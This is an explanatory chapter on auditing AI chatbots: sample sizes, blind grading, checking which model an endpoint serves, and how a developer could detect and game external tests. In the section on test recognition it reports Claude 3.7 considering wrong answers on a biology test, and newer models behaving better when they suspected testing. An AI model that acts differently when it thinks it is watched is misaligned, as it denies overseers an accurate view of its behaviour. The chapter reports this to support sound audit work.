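Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, one trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, and all 300 succeed with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1 percent, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. A chatbot that fails more often than that would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

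The same reasoning works for any reasonably large number of trials, n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A failure rate below 1 percent can still be bad. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand answers would do so about 1,000 times in a million answers, yet it has a 74 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

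The rule applies only to independent trials, so repeats of the same prompt can't each count as a full trial. If those 200 prompts produced no failures in five runs each, the 294 effective trials would give a limit of about 1 percent, not the 0.3 percent (3/1,000) that comes from counting every run. But testers can't measure how strongly failures cluster when they see none, so a cautious tester would count only the 200 prompts and report a limit of 1.5 percent.

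*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about the side effects of treatments, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a study detected no harm, and advises checking how thoroughly the study looked for it. If graders miss half of a chatbot's failures, the upper limit on its failure rate after 300 clean trials doubles to about 2 percent. The limit also applies only to the kinds of use the tester sampled, so 300 everyday questions reveal little about what happens when somebody tries hard to break the safeguards.

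### Grading, records and the plan

Graders should work from written criteria and shouldn't know which version of a question produced an answer. Someone who expects worse answers about women may grade those answers more harshly without meaning to. Formatting can reveal where an answer came from, so Wang and colleagues reduced the website's answers to plain text before grading.

Two graders are better than one, because they often disagree. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants scored each reply for behavior such as flattery and encouraging delusions. The correlation between their scores was only 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for overall good and bad conduct, though the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used. AI graders do well on questions with clear answers. Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 automatically graded results by hand and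 agreed with 98.7 percent of them. A tester who wants an AI to judge medical advice should first compare its grades with doctors' grades.

The tester should save every answer in full, along with the date, plan, settings, location and the model name shown on the screen, though a different model may have answered. A checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also includes whether the researchers used an API or a website, whether each question began a new conversation, and the exact API version. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later test contradicts an earlier one or the product has changed. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. In the pseudoscience study, the standard version of Grok on X went from strong endorsement to almost none in three months, while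 the API's score stayed at about 75.

Before collecting any answers, the tester should write down the main comparison, the number of questions, the reasons for discarding an answer, and the result that would count as a failure. Choosing the comparison afterwards makes false alarms likely. If a chatbot treats everyone equally and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for this across every comparison, not just the ones a researcher wants to report. The tester can leave a dated copy of the plan with someone independent to prove that it didn't change later.

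### A worked example: medical advice in Spanish

Suppose a health charity wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. (The charity, the chatbot and all the figures are invented.) The charity decides to test the claim that when adults in the United States ask the free web version everyday health questions, its answers contain serious errors more often in Spanish. A serious error is a statement or omission that could lead someone to delay necessary care or do something harmful.

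The charity writes down in advance how it will interpret the result. If the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is above zero, the charity will call the Spanish answers worse. If the whole interval is above 5 percentage points, it will call the difference worrying. If the interval is entirely between −5 and 5, it will report that there is no important difference.

The charity draws questions at random from a nurse helpline's log, half from callers who spoke Spanish and half from callers who spoke English. Translators put each question into the other language. It uses both groups because translations can sound stiff, and if only the Spanish questions were translations, the test would partly measure how the chatbot handles stiff writing. The charity also rewords the English version of every question to see how much wording alone affects the answers.

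To find how many questions it needs, the charity uses Miller's formula for paired comparisons, which in simpler notation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + N/K) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, 0.05, and K is the number of times each version of a question is asked. V is the variance across questions of the true difference between the two languages. N is the variance that chance adds when each version is asked once. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. A small pilot study suggests V is about 0.055 and N about 0.09.

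If the charity asks each version once, it needs 455 questions and 910 answers. If it asks three times, it needs 267 questions and 1,602 answers. Preparing a question takes about an hour, and translating and grading an answer takes ten minutes. Asking three times therefore saves about 188 hours of preparation and adds about 115 hours of translation and grading. The charity chooses three runs and rounds up to 300 questions in case it loses some. With the reworded English version included, it will collect 2,700 answers.

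Thirty volunteers in the same state open new accounts in their own names. They leave web search on its default setting, because the claim is about what customers get, but turn memory off so that earlier questions can't affect later answers. Each volunteer types in 30 questions a day for three days, in random order, and starts a new chat for each one.

Blind grading is difficult here because a doctor can see what language an answer is in, so the charity has every answer translated into the other language. One doctor grades all the answers in English and another grades them all in Spanish, without knowing which are translations. Translation mistakes then affect the chatbot's Spanish answers in the English set and its English answers in the Spanish set, so they should roughly cancel out. A third doctor settles disagreements. The charity also plants 60 answers with serious errors, 30 from each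 language, and the doctors catch 28 of the English ones and 27 of the Spanish ones.

The doctors find serious errors in 81 of the 900 answers to the original English questions (9 percent) and 135 of the 900 Spanish answers (15 percent). For each question, the charity subtracts the English error rate from the Spanish one. These 300 differences average 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error is 30/√300, or 1.73, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 6 ± 1.96 × 1.73, or 2.6 to 9.4 points.

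The reworded English questions have an error rate of 9.7 percent, and the interval for their difference from the original English runs from −2.0 to 3.4. Wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Under its own rules, the charity can call the Spanish answers worse, but it can't call the difference worrying, because the interval includes values below 5. It could justifiably write:

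> From October 6 to 8, 2026, the free web version of this chatbot made serious errors in 15 percent of its answers to everyday health questions in Spanish and 9 percent in English, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 9.4). We took a random sample of 300 questions from a US nurse helpline and asked each one three times in each language, through new accounts with memory off. We can't say whether the true difference is above the 5 points we had set as worrying, or what causes it.

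The charity could not claim that the developer neglected Spanish speakers or that anyone came to harm, and it could not extend the result to French, the paid version or the API. "Two-thirds more serious errors in Spanish" would be an accurate headline, but readers should also learn that at least 85 percent of the answers in each language had no serious error.

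## How to establish which model gave the answers

A tester names a model in each request but doesn't know which model answered it. The request goes to an endpoint, an address at which a provider offers one named model. The provider may be the model's developer, a company that hosts open-weight models, or a reseller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that any provider can save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one, usually made by quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely. A busy provider may also send some requests to a different version, and a developer may update a model without telling anyone.

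It matters which model gave the answers when somebody applies a result to the named model in general, or to the same product a month later. If a charity only reports what a chatbot told customers on three days in October, the result holds whichever model was behind it.

The obvious checks don't work well. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models gave at most their family name and developer. They correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5 percent of the time, and a hidden instruction could often make a model claim to be Llama. Exam scores also do little to reveal compression. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on a widely used test of general knowledge, and a compressed version scored 77.8. Turning off the randomness and looking for identical answers doesn't work either. In Cai and colleagues' test of 100 questions, the answers from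 commercial endpoints never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

### Updates and the 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions and seemed to confirm this. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether 1,000 numbers were prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52 to 10 percent.

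A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study had found changes in behavior, not a loss of ability. The study's first version tested only prime numbers. The essay tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, which produced the figures above. But they drew from all composites in a range, including even numbers, while the essay had excluded any number with a factor below 30. The March model could spot the easy ones, which probably explains much of its 84 percent.

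The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June model put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June model solved 70 percent of the problems, compared with 52 percent for the March model.

The study is still a good example in one respect, because the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Between March and June, 27 percent of the model's answers to an opinion survey changed. That would mean little if the same version's answers varied that much from one run to the next. The two March runs differed on 2.8 percent of the questions, and the two June runs on 7.0 percent.

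The March and June versions had separate names, so API customers could choose between them. An update is harder to notice when the name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that the GPT-5 endpoint whose behavior reversed within two months had a name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. Testers should request a dated version when they can.

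### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether an endpoint's answers could plausibly have come from the model it advertises. The tester must run their own copy of that model for comparison, so the method suits open-weight models such as Meta's Llama.

The tester first sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and the reference model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then compares the answers using a string kernel, a function that takes two pieces of text and returns a number measuring how similar they are. The kernel that worked best for Gao and colleagues lines up two answers and counts the positions where they match.

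The tester then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how far apart the two sets of answers are:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here k is the kernel, p and p′ are two different answers from the reference model, q and q′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all such pairs. The first two terms measure how similar each model's answers are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are to the other model's. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero.

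Suppose the task is to finish the sentence "The polls close", and the kernel counts matching words. The reference model answers "at seven tonight" three times and "at seven sharp" once. The endpoint answers "at seven tonight" once and "at seven sharp" three times. A pair of identical answers scores 3, and a pair of different answers scores 2. Within each set, three of the six pairs are identical, so the average score is 2.5. Between the sets, 6 of the 16 pairs are identical, so the average score is 38/16, or 2.375. The MMD is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.375 = 0.25.

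To find out whether 0.25 is large, the tester pools all eight answers, splits them at random into two groups of four, and recalculates the MMD. If the endpoint serves the reference model, it shouldn't matter which answer came from where, so the real grouping should look like any other. There are 70 ways to assign the answers to the two groups, and 34 of them give an MMD of at least 0.25. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or 0.49, and the tester has no reason to suspect the endpoint. If the reference model had always answered "tonight" and the endpoint always "sharp", the MMD would have been 2. Only 2 of the 70 groupings would give an MMD that large, so the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.03.

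A real test uses more prompts and longer answers, compares only answers to the same prompt, and tries a random selection of groupings. (Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the reference model instead of reshuffling, but found the same trends both ways.)

Researchers tried the test on five models, comparing each with compressed versions and with one that had a watermark, a hidden pattern in its choice of words. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4 percent. Power varied a lot between models. The test detected 8-bit compression of Llama 3 8B 79 percent of the time, but the same compression of Llama 3.1 8B only 8 percent of the time.

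In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Endpoints run by Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that the company didn't see the results before publication.

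A failed test shows that the endpoint's answers differ from the reference model's, but not why. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one endpoint that failed every time because it dropped the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the failure rate fell to 21 percent.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the models are the same either. Suppose the reference model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, while the endpoint splits its answers evenly between "yes no" and "no yes". The two never give the same answer, but each word is equally common in each position, so the true MMD is zero. Real models are unlikely to differ so neatly. A more realistic problem is a difference too small for the sample to detect.

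### When the provider substitutes only some answers

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from compressed, 8-bit versions of them. When 20 percent of the answers came from the compressed version, model equality testing flagged the mixture about 5 percent of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an endpoint with no substitution. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20 percent of the time even when every answer came from the compressed version.

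Mixing is hard to detect because the MMD is a squared distance. If a provider substitutes a share ρ of its answers at random, the MMD falls to ρ² of its full value, so substituting one answer in five leaves only 4 percent of it. A tester would need a great many more samples to compensate.

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank-based uniformity test with model equality testing, using 100 queries to the endpoint for each. Model equality testing used 10 prompts, sent ten times each, while their test used 100 prompts, sent once each. Their test also requires the tester to run the reference model 100 times on every prompt, on the tester's own computer.

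The reference model then scores all the answers. Before each token (a word or part of a word), it ranks every token it might write next, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains. An answer made of predictable words gets a low score. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.73. When both models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from even:

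ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give 0.03. Ranks of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 give 0.87, because the endpoint keeps producing words that are unlikely under the reference model.

The rank-based test detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model with an average power of 0.39 across substitution rates from zero to 100 percent, compared with 0.21 for model equality testing. It also did better when the provider had secretly added instructions to ignore safety rules, with a power of 0.86 to 0.90 against 0.75 to 0.82. But neither test reliably detected the smaller change to 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, where power never exceeded 0.09. To use the rank-based test, the tester also needs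 the model's weights and must know the provider's settings, and Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider who knew how it worked.

### Allowing for honest differences

Testers can't easily know the settings, because two honest companies can serve the same model at different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees, or add their own default instructions. A test that accepts only one setup may wrongly flag them as cheating. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) of the company TokenRhythm Technologies address this by testing the endpoint against a range of legitimate setups.

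Their method rests on the idea that an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. It starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave to a token. Each answer gets a score:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If an answer's surprisal is 60, and the reference model's own answers would average 36 at those points with a standard deviation of 6, then the answer's score z is 4. The tester then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift caused by legitimate settings, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, the tester runs the reference model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and chooses a limit high enough that all of them pass. In the experiments,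 the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, each serving a Qwen or Gemma model. No endpoint's false-alarm rate was above 6.9 percent. They then mixed in real answers from other models. When one answer in ten was a substitute, a test of 200 queries detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Each test cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

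In the same comparison, with 10 percent substitution, the rank-based test and model equality testing had no power once they had to tolerate the same range of setups. The versions of these tests used were the API-TAIL paper's own adaptations, so independent confirmation would be welcome. The result is plausible, though, because the older tests are designed to detect any difference, and here they had to ignore most differences.

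API-TAIL is poor at detecting closely related models. One deployment of the previous Qwen release was nearly undetectable in long answers, with a power of at most 0.07 even when it wrote a quarter of them. The method also depends on a good list of legitimate setups. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27 percent of the time on short answers. The test also almost always flagged long answers from a provider that openly adds its own instructions, though that provider may well have been serving the right model.

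API-TAIL also counts some compressed versions as legitimate, so it's unsuitable for checking whether a provider has compressed a model. That requires model equality testing or the rank-based test, with the settings matched as closely as possible. All three tests need the model's weights.

### Closed models: comparing dates

Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-6 independently, so a tester has no reference model for it. One option is to use model equality testing to compare the endpoint's current answers with its answers from an earlier date.

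In a study that lasts several weeks, the tester can run the same few dozen prompts at the start, middle and end. Running them twice on the first day shows how much the answers vary without an update. If the later answers differ by clearly more than that, the service has changed, and the tester should report results from before and after the change separately.

This comparison can prove that something changed, but not whether it was the weights, the instructions, a filter or the settings. It also can't show that the first day's answers came from the advertised model. If nothing seems to have changed, the tester has learned only that any change was too small to show up in the answers to those prompts.

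### Comparing a reseller with the developer

Resellers are easier to check, because the developer's own endpoint can be the reference. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three services and compared all 24 endpoints with the official ones.

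Some differences were large. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller to judge Gemini's medical advice would have attributed the errors of another company's model to Gemini.

The team also used fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its typical answers. A program called LLMmap sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One "GPT-5-mini" matched the full GPT-5, which a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply, so that mismatch may have an innocent explanation. In a trial where the researchers knew which models they were testing, LLMmap wrongly flagged genuine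 endpoints 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions, while model equality testing missed 19 percent.

According to Zhang and colleagues, a difference in scores proves that the reseller's endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one. A fingerprint match with another model is evidence of substitution, but it doesn't prove which model is running or that anyone meant to deceive. Fingerprinting can identify only models in its library, and a good match one day doesn't establish which model will answer the next.

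OpenRouter, which ISD used for its election study, discloses where it sends requests, so it isn't a shadow API. Testers can still reduce their uncertainty about which model answered by choosing one provider and turning off fallback routing, which sends requests elsewhere when that provider is unavailable.

### Fingerprints made of mistakes

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tells models apart using moderately obscure questions that one model answers consistently, sometimes with the same mistake every time, while other models answer differently. Easier questions are less useful because all good models give the same answer, as they do when asked for the capital of France, and on very obscure ones a model's answer changes each time.

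The tester asks the official endpoint for little-known facts with numerical answers, rephrases each question several ways, and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same. The tester then asks the official endpoint these questions again and counts how many answers change. Suppose 20 of 200 change. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 16 percent. If a reseller's answers differ from the official endpoint's original answers on 60 of the 200 questions, the probability of a result that extreme at a 16 percent rate is far below one in 10,000, so the tester can conclude that the two endpoints differ.

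Fang and colleagues tested this method on 16 commercial endpoints. It caught all 155 substitutions by a model of the same price class or cheaper, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. It still worked when they varied the instructions and settings. In simulations, a version of the test caught 95 percent of cases in which only 15 percent of requests went to a substitute. Outside the laboratory, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Once the fingerprint exists, checking an endpoint that claims to serve GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

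*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes another fingerprint, based on requests for random output. Models are bad at producing random output, and their patterns differ. A tester can use these patterns to help identify the model and estimate what share of requests a provider diverts to a different one.

Fingerprints work well for exposing a reseller that substitutes a different model, unless the reseller recognizes the questions and passes them to the real one. They don't help against the developer of a closed model, because the tester has to take the fingerprint from the developer's own endpoint. If the developer had compressed the model before the tester's first query, the fingerprint would describe the compressed model, and every later check would pass.

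Some recent chips have secure hardware that can certify which weights and software produced an answer. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, this slowed a busy server by less than 3 percent. But the company running the model has to install the system and publish the certificates, so a tester can't use it without the company's cooperation. For a closed model, a tester can honestly report only what the developer's endpoint returned under a given model name between two dates.

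## When the developer can recognise the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody touches the steering wheel. When the software detected signs like this, it turned the pollution controls fully on, then relaxed them once the car was back on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta passed in the laboratory but emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxide on the road. The researchers needed no help from Volkswagen, which admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

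A company can also find out what the testers look at and fix only that. At the end of 2025 Reuters described internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese regulators were checking for fraudulent ads by searching Meta's ad library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify advertisers' identities, according to another reprint, Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam ads they found. Within weeks they were finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and then none for several days, according to the blog Awesome Capital's summary of the Reuters story (2025). Japan did not impose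 the verification rules.

Meta denies that it intended to mislead anyone. Its spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and Identity Week, which carries his reply, mentions a 50 percent fall in user-reported scams. The deletions did remove real scams, but once staff had removed whatever the regulators' searches returned, those searches could no longer show how many scams were left. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act over scam ads, according to AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

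A chatbot's developer could recognise a tester's account and send its questions to a better model, or correct the chatbot's answers to the tester's questions without fixing its answers to similar ones. By contrast, a provider that substitutes a cheaper model to save money gives everyone a worse product. Nobody seems to have caught an AI developer using either tactic on an uninvited tester. The nearest case may be the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for a public leaderboard. Research on the subject consists mostly of mathematics and simulations, which can show how easy such cheating would be but not how common it is.

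### How few answers a developer would have to change

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider a system that makes yes-or-no decisions and a tester who checks whether two groups get a yes equally often. The tester tolerates a small gap between the groups. A company whose system would fail can pass by changing some of the answers it sends to the tester, and the number it must change is at least

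(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

Suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women, and the tester tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points. The tester submits 400 invented applicants, half of them women. Each time the lender changes a woman's rejection to an approval, the women's approval rate rises by 1/200, or half a point. The lender needs to hide only 1 point of the 6-point gap, so it can pass by changing 2 of its 400 answers.

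Cheating gets easier if one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 applicants are women, changing one answer moves the women's approval rate by 2.5 points. Hiding a 5-point excess would then take two changes, compared with ten in the balanced set.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented health charity that found more serious errors in a chatbot's Spanish answers than in its English ones. If the developer had recognized the volunteers and quietly corrected about 25 of the 135 bad Spanish answers, the lower end of the confidence interval would have fallen to about zero. The charity could then no longer have concluded that the Spanish answers were worse.

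### Catching changes with canary queries

A canary query is an input whose true output the tester already knows from another source. If the company returns something different, the tester knows somebody has altered the answer. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true outputs through crowdsourcing or from the company's public API.

Suppose the tester puts k canaries into a set of n questions, and the company alters m of the n answers. The company may recognize some canaries and leave them alone, so let q be the probability that it fails to recognize one. Each canary then has a probability of qm/n of exposing the company, and the probability that at least one does is

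1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

Suppose a test has 400 questions, 20 of them canaries, and the company can't recognize any of the canaries. If it alters two answers, the chance that at least one belongs to a canary is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent. If it alters 40, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The 88 percent falls to 64 if the company has a 50 percent chance of recognizing each canary and doesn't alter the ones it recognizes.

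Canaries are therefore good at catching large alterations but poor at catching small ones. To have a 95 percent chance of catching just two changes, the tester would need to know about 311 of the 400 answers in advance, which would leave little to test. Focusing on large problems helps, because a lender with a 25-point gap has to change 40 answers to get down to 5 points.

Godinot and colleagues also calculated the chance of detection for real datasets. For a model that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, hiding half of a 16-point racial gap required changing 39 of 1,389 answers. Twenty canaries would catch this 37 percent of the time, and 50 canaries 68 percent of the time. For a set of 18,225 social media posts in which one language group made up 8 percent, seven changes were enough, and 50 canaries would catch them less than 2 percent of the time.

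A chatbot is harder to check this way because its wording varies from one answer to the next, so a different answer doesn't prove that anyone interfered. The best canaries would be questions that the system answers the same way every time, like the obscure numerical facts that Fang and colleagues use as fingerprints. Testers should compare their results with the answer customers normally get, even if that answer is wrong. If a chatbot has been telling everyone that Ohio's registration deadline is a week later than it is, and a tester's account suddenly gets the right date, the developer may have recognized the tester. Or it may have just fixed the mistake for everyone, so somebody should immediately check from an ordinary account.

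### What a single channel can't reveal

Canaries work because the tester knows something that didn't come through the channel under test. A tester without such knowledge can't catch a careful company. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* for a tester who receives every answer through one interface. The company knows the questions and what the tester will calculate from the answers. If its real answers would fail, it can work out a set that would pass and send that instead. An honest company with a fair system could have sent the same answers, so asking more questions doesn't help.

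The proof concerns the special audit interfaces that companies build for regulators. A tester who uses the public interface is in a stronger position because customers use it too, and a developer that gave everyone the improved answers would have fixed its product. But the tester loses this advantage if the developer can identify the tester's account.

A company can even answer every question truthfully during the test and change its model later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). They assume that the new model must give the same answers as the old one to all the test questions, since the tester could ask them again. They prove that if a model has enough capacity to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing the questions limits changes to its other answers better than picking questions at random. Earlier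 researchers had hoped that well-chosen questions would limit those changes.

Random questions don't provide much protection either. The gap between two groups can be anything from −1 (only the second group gets approvals) to 1 (only the first does), a range of 2. If the company's model can fit anything, the range still open to it after the test is

2 − (share of the first group tested) − (share of the second group tested)

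If a tester asks the model about one in ten people in each group, the range narrows only to 1.8. People can ask a chatbot an unlimited number of questions, so a test covers almost none of them.

A company loses very little accuracy by choosing a model that can do this. In experiments with four kinds of simple model on three datasets, the most manipulable version of a model was usually within 1 percent of the best version's accuracy. The best versions were mostly easy to audit, so this is a problem only with a company that wants to cheat. The experiments didn't include language models, which have much greater capacity. A company could also leave its model alone and attach a list of approved answers to known questions.

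They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. That would certainly help, but an uninvited tester can also come back without warning and ask new questions. The theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes the test is over. A company that switches models after the first test can't know when the next test will be, so it has to keep the better model running or risk being caught.

### Looking like an ordinary customer

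The simplest defense is to make the test hard to notice, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation. An account registered to a research institute that asks 400 questions about elections in an hour looks like a test. A developer would be less likely to notice 30 volunteers who each ask a few of those questions a day among their usual ones. Standard benchmarks are the easiest tests to recognize. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones whose software boosts performance during common benchmarks.

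Sending questions one at a time also helps. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can cheat more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. In the lending example, a company that receives all 400 applications together can calculate that it must change two answers and choose which two. If the applications arrive over three weeks, the company has to decide about each applicant without knowing who will come next, so it will probably change more answers than it needs to.

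In their paper on audit interfaces, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest disguising tests by changing internet addresses and imitating normal users, but inventing an identity can breach a developer's terms. Volunteers who use their own accounts avoid that problem. Questions from real users, which are also useful for sampling, help disguise a test because they contain the misspellings and irrelevant details that test questions usually lack.

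A tester should also repeat the test months later. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but started rejecting them several months after a firmware update. HP had programmed the delay, which made the change harder to detect.

Even if the developer treats everyone alike, a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues show reasoning in which Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers to a biology test, then recognized that someone might be testing its honesty and answered correctly. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that newer Claude models attacked less in a replayed hacking scenario and more often said they were being tested.

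### Comparing two channels

The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by comparing its cars' emissions on the road with those in the laboratory. A tester can similarly compare an AI system's answers through two channels, as long as the company doesn't know that the second one is part of the test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that a regulator put most of its questions through the official audit interface and check some of the answers against the public one. Other researchers compared TikTok's official API with its public interface in this way during the 2024 European elections and found discrepancies.

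The two channels rarely match perfectly. A hiring system's audit interface might have a field for the applicant's sex, while its public page accepts only a résumé. The tester can guess the sex from the first name, but some guesses will be wrong, so even an honest company will show some mismatches. If the guesses are wrong 5.8 percent of the time, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and rarely more than 12. A tester who finds 30 has good reason to suspect that the company has altered its answers.

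Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried the method on census data, with a model that predicted high incomes for women far less often than for men. They simulated a company that hid this from the regulator by changing 32 percent of the negative predictions for women. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the method detected the alteration 70 percent of the time. The regulator must estimate the error rate of its guesses independently of the company, because the company could exaggerate the rate and lead the regulator to dismiss the mismatches as ordinary errors.

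The method doesn't need the company's cooperation if both channels are public. But a chatbot's API and website are a poor pair because they give different answers even when nobody is cheating. It would be better to compare two kinds of account on the same product, with the same plan, location and memory settings. An organization like ISD could ask its questions from its own account and have volunteers ask a random sample of them from their own accounts on the same day. If the organization's account gets clearly better answers, the developer may be giving it special treatment.

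A mismatch between the two channels doesn't prove dishonesty. Meta once gave academics faulty data through the research program Social Science One, and news coverage described this as a big mistake rather than a deception. The tester can report that the channels differ without claiming to know why.

### Knowledge the developer doesn't have

A tester with only one channel may still know roughly what honest answers should look like. In the 2025 paper, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study testers who have cases with known correct answers. When a company changes its answers to make two groups look equal, it usually gets wrong some cases it would otherwise have got right. The tester counts the errors and becomes suspicious if there are more than a good model would make.

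This works only if the company doesn't know what the tester expects. If the tester uses a public dataset, the company can look up the correct answers and choose replies that are fair enough and accurate enough to pass. The paper proves that such replies exist whenever a fair and honest company could have passed the test.

Keeping the test cases private helps, but often not enough. Using photographs of celebrities and employment data from the US census, the researchers simulated companies that altered their answers with standard methods for reducing bias. A company could often hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the task was to recognize whether somebody was smiling, the amount a company could hide fell to zero as the number of test cases rose from 100 to 5,000. In the other three cases they show, a company could still hide some unfairness even with the largest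 test. All good models recognize smiles well, so extra errors stand out. On a hard task, an unaltered model also makes many errors, which makes the altered answers hard to pick out.

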